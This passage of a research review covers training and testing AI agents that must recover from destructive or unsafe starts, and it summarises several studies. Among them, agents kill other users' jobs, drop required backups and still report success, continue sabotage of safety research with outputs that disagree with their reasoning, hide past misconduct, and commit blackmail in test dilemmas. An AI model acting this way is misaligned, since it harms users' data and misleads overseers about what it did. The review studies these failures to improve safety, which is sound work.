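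Speed matters in this case. If the deletion removes 5 GB per second, an agent that stops it after 10 seconds saves 260 GB, while one that first reads logs for 40 seconds saves 110 GB. The practice server must therefore keep running while the model writes its reasoning, and the trainer must copy a running process as well as files. The benefit is that the reward can reflect many degrees of success, so a group of runs rarely ends with identical scores.

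In the last row, the engineer asked for 100 GB of free space, and more than 310 GB is free after the deletion. A reward that measured only disk space, the ordinary test of success, would therefore give full marks to every run in the group, including runs that hid the loss.

A good recovery is also hard to define once harm has occurred. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, collected judgments on 1,130 pairs of recovery plans for agents that had caused harm. People tended to prefer quick plans aimed at the immediate problem over thorough, long-term ones, but their priorities changed with the situation. When two people rated the same pair, their agreement was low, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anyone designing a reward for recovery therefore has to choose whose priorities it reflects.

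The same researchers built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks that begin on a real Ubuntu system after something has gone wrong, such as a leak of personal data or a malicious process running. They did not train the agent, but had it propose several plans and used a model trained on the human judgments to choose among them. Human raters preferred the results to those of the unaided agent by 120 Elo points, or in about two comparisons out of three. These tasks are forced starts in the environment and could also be used for training. However, the set-up assumes that something else has already detected the harm, whereas the disk-cleaning agent has to notice it on its own.

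### Resuming agents in the middle of a task

Developers already use forced starts to test agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test built from real coding sessions inside the company. Anthropic took sessions in which a model had deleted files, overwritten others' work or killed jobs without permission, and cut each one just before the destructive act. Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote a single action from that point, and a language model judged it.

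Both models acted destructively in fewer than half of the cases, although every original session had gone on to do so. The outcome was apparently still open at these points, which makes them good places to end training prefixes. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the sessions. So the source of a prefix can matter for agents, at least in testing.

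A test of one action needs no practice server because the action isn't carried out. For the same reason, it cannot show whether an agent that avoided the deletion went on to finish the task safely. Anthropic covered more of the task in another test, where an agent takes over a half-finished job under time pressure with nobody to ask. A language model simulates the tools, and the test counts both destructive actions and giving up too early as failures. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of cases and ineffective in another 0.5%.

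The results were worse when the transcript already contained misconduct. External testers gave models the transcript of an AI research agent that had begun to compromise safety research in small ways. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without such a transcript, Mythos Preview never compromised the research. A model's behavior in unforced runs can therefore be a poor guide to what it does after a bad start. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its outputs also disagreed with its reasoning, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6.

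Measuring the effect of earlier misconduct directly would require pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether the agent has already done something destructive. These two kinds of test do not provide such pairs, because they use different tasks and definitions of failure. The external testers also point out that a model might never start such sabotage by itself, and so would not reach these states in actual use.

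Models that stop misbehaving may still fail to report what they did. Wang and colleagues had models continue their 500 synthetic transcripts of misbehaving agents. Recent models stopped the misconduct much more often than older ones, but they rarely acknowledged without prompting that the earlier actions were wrong. For the prefix that ends after the deletion, stopping would be only half of the right behaviour, because the agent could behave perfectly from then on without the engineer learning why the shop is offline.

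Forced or simulated tests can also miss failures that occur in ordinary use, as Anthropic found. When a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job, it ended similar jobs belonging to every user, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic had not expected incidents this severe, because its automated tests were poor imitations of long sessions on networked computers.

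In resumed sessions, an earlier version of Mythos Preview was less likely to act destructively if it reasoned first. Anthropic tested this by strengthening patterns in the model's internal activity. Strengthening patterns associated with perfectionism or caution led to more reasoning and fewer destructive actions, while strengthening those associated with calm had the opposite effect. Training a model to stop and think might therefore help with hazards missing from the training prefixes. But when Anthropic compared the model before and after its main behavioural training, some changes seemed to come from training data that had reinforced very similar behaviour, which suggests narrower transfer.

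### Recoveries that drop a safeguard

Recovery from an ordinary error can be dangerous. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent turns to `old-builds`, which it has been told to back up before deleting, but the backup service is down. The agent could wait or ask what to do, or it could delete the directory without a copy and report that the disk has enough space.

In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models for this kind of shortcut on 12 tasks. The agents had to back up files before changing them, scan files before uploading them, or check access rights before querying a database. In some runs, the researchers made the protective service fail temporarily. Other runs had faults at random points or no faults.

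| Condition | Runs that lost a required protection | Runs that dropped it after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 84 of 251 | None possible |
| Random fault | 37.2% | 9 of 247 |
| Fault in the protective service | 49.4% | 41 of 249 |

Many agents skipped the protection even when everything worked, so the faults explain only part of the losses. The models also differed greatly. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with a targeted fault, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped it from the start in 25 of 36. Several of the models were already old when the study was done, so the rates may not apply to the best current agents.

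Of the 50 runs that dropped a protection after a fault, 39 completed the user's task. A training reward based on completion alone would have reinforced dropping the protection in those 39 runs. The coding agents trained with DAgger-style methods had rewards or labels with the same weakness, because software tests and the teacher's actions do not necessarily reveal a skipped safeguard.

Agents sometimes planned unprotected operations even after being told that a safeguard had failed. In a follow-up with 1,296 runs, this happened in 68 runs after a verification tool had returned a genuine negative result. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped protections more often when failures could repeat, in 7 of 36 runs when the service failed once and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend.

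Ma and colleagues then added a program outside the model that blocked any operation that lacked its required protection. They observed no losses in the runs with this program, but blocking alone left many tasks unfinished. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when the program only blocked operations, and 21 of 33 when it also described the remaining safe alternatives. The experiment involved no training, but the result is relevant to designing a practice environment. If a prefix leaves no safe way to finish, the agent can learn only to stop. Prefixes with a safe alternative, such as a second backup service, also let the agent learn to finish the task safely.

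### Training agents on bad starts

Few published studies train agents to recover from inserted unsafe actions. Most training from unsafe starts inserts reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues define a run as a request, a reasoning trace and an answer, with no tool results in between. The closest work with agents differs from injected prefixes in important ways:

- *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) trains tool-using agents on repaired versions of their own failed runs. The repair has to remove the unsafe behaviour and still serve the user's legitimate goal.
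- OpenAI found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits by a user. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits during the run. This puts the agent in difficult states through its environment, and the agent's own past actions remain its own.
- *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) trains models on transcripts in which early tool calls are wrong and later ones correct them. The aim is speed, and the model is supposed to learn to make early guesses as well as to fix them.
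- *SENTINEL* (2026) uses an agent's failures to create new training tasks, which the agent then attempts from the beginning. It aims at competence with tools in general.

Training on other models' complete runs carries over to unforced runs of new tasks, according to Plaut's *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026). Plaut collected 3,888 runs of the ToolEmu tasks from 27 models and trained four smaller models to prefer the safer of two runs of the same task. Each model trained on 72 tasks and was tested on the other 72, choosing every step itself. Before training, the models tended to act at the first opportunity without looking for more information. Afterwards they were much safer, and they kept 84% of the gain when Plaut then trained them for helpfulness. One of the four had contributed no runs to the collection, and its results were similar.

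However, the safer a trained model was, the less helpful it tended to be. Some runs in the collection were both safe and helpful. In these, the agent typically gathered information and then offered the user clear options, which would also be a good response to the disk-cleaning request. None of the training schemes reliably taught this behavior, even when they rewarded both safety and helpfulness. Recovery training could have the same problem, because stopping is easier to learn than finding out which directory is safe to delete.

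*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its production models, suggests that improvement on a narrow test may not carry over beyond it, although the study did not use injected prefixes. To stop models from committing blackmail and sabotage in fictional ethical dilemmas, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in dilemmas much like those in the test. This reduced misconduct on the test only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the examples also explained the model's reasons, and to about 1% with more data. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits of other situations.

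Training on a much smaller set of examples, in which the model advises a user facing a dilemma, worked as well on the test and better in an audit. These examples were conversations without tools, whereas the test required the model to act with tools. Training on conversations can therefore carry over to tool use if it teaches the right thing. For training on injected prefixes, this suggests that teaching the model to explain why a deletion is dangerous may transfer better than teaching it only to stop, and that the trainer should test on hazards unlike those in the prefixes.

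The format of the training data matters too. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 models misbehaved in these dilemmas largely because nearly all of their safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. Adding tool descriptions to such training substantially reduced misconduct in the agent tests, even though the user's requests stayed the same and didn't require the tools. Trainers could make the same easy addition to methods such as RECAP, but agents would still need practice with real consequences to learn how to stop a deletion that is already running.
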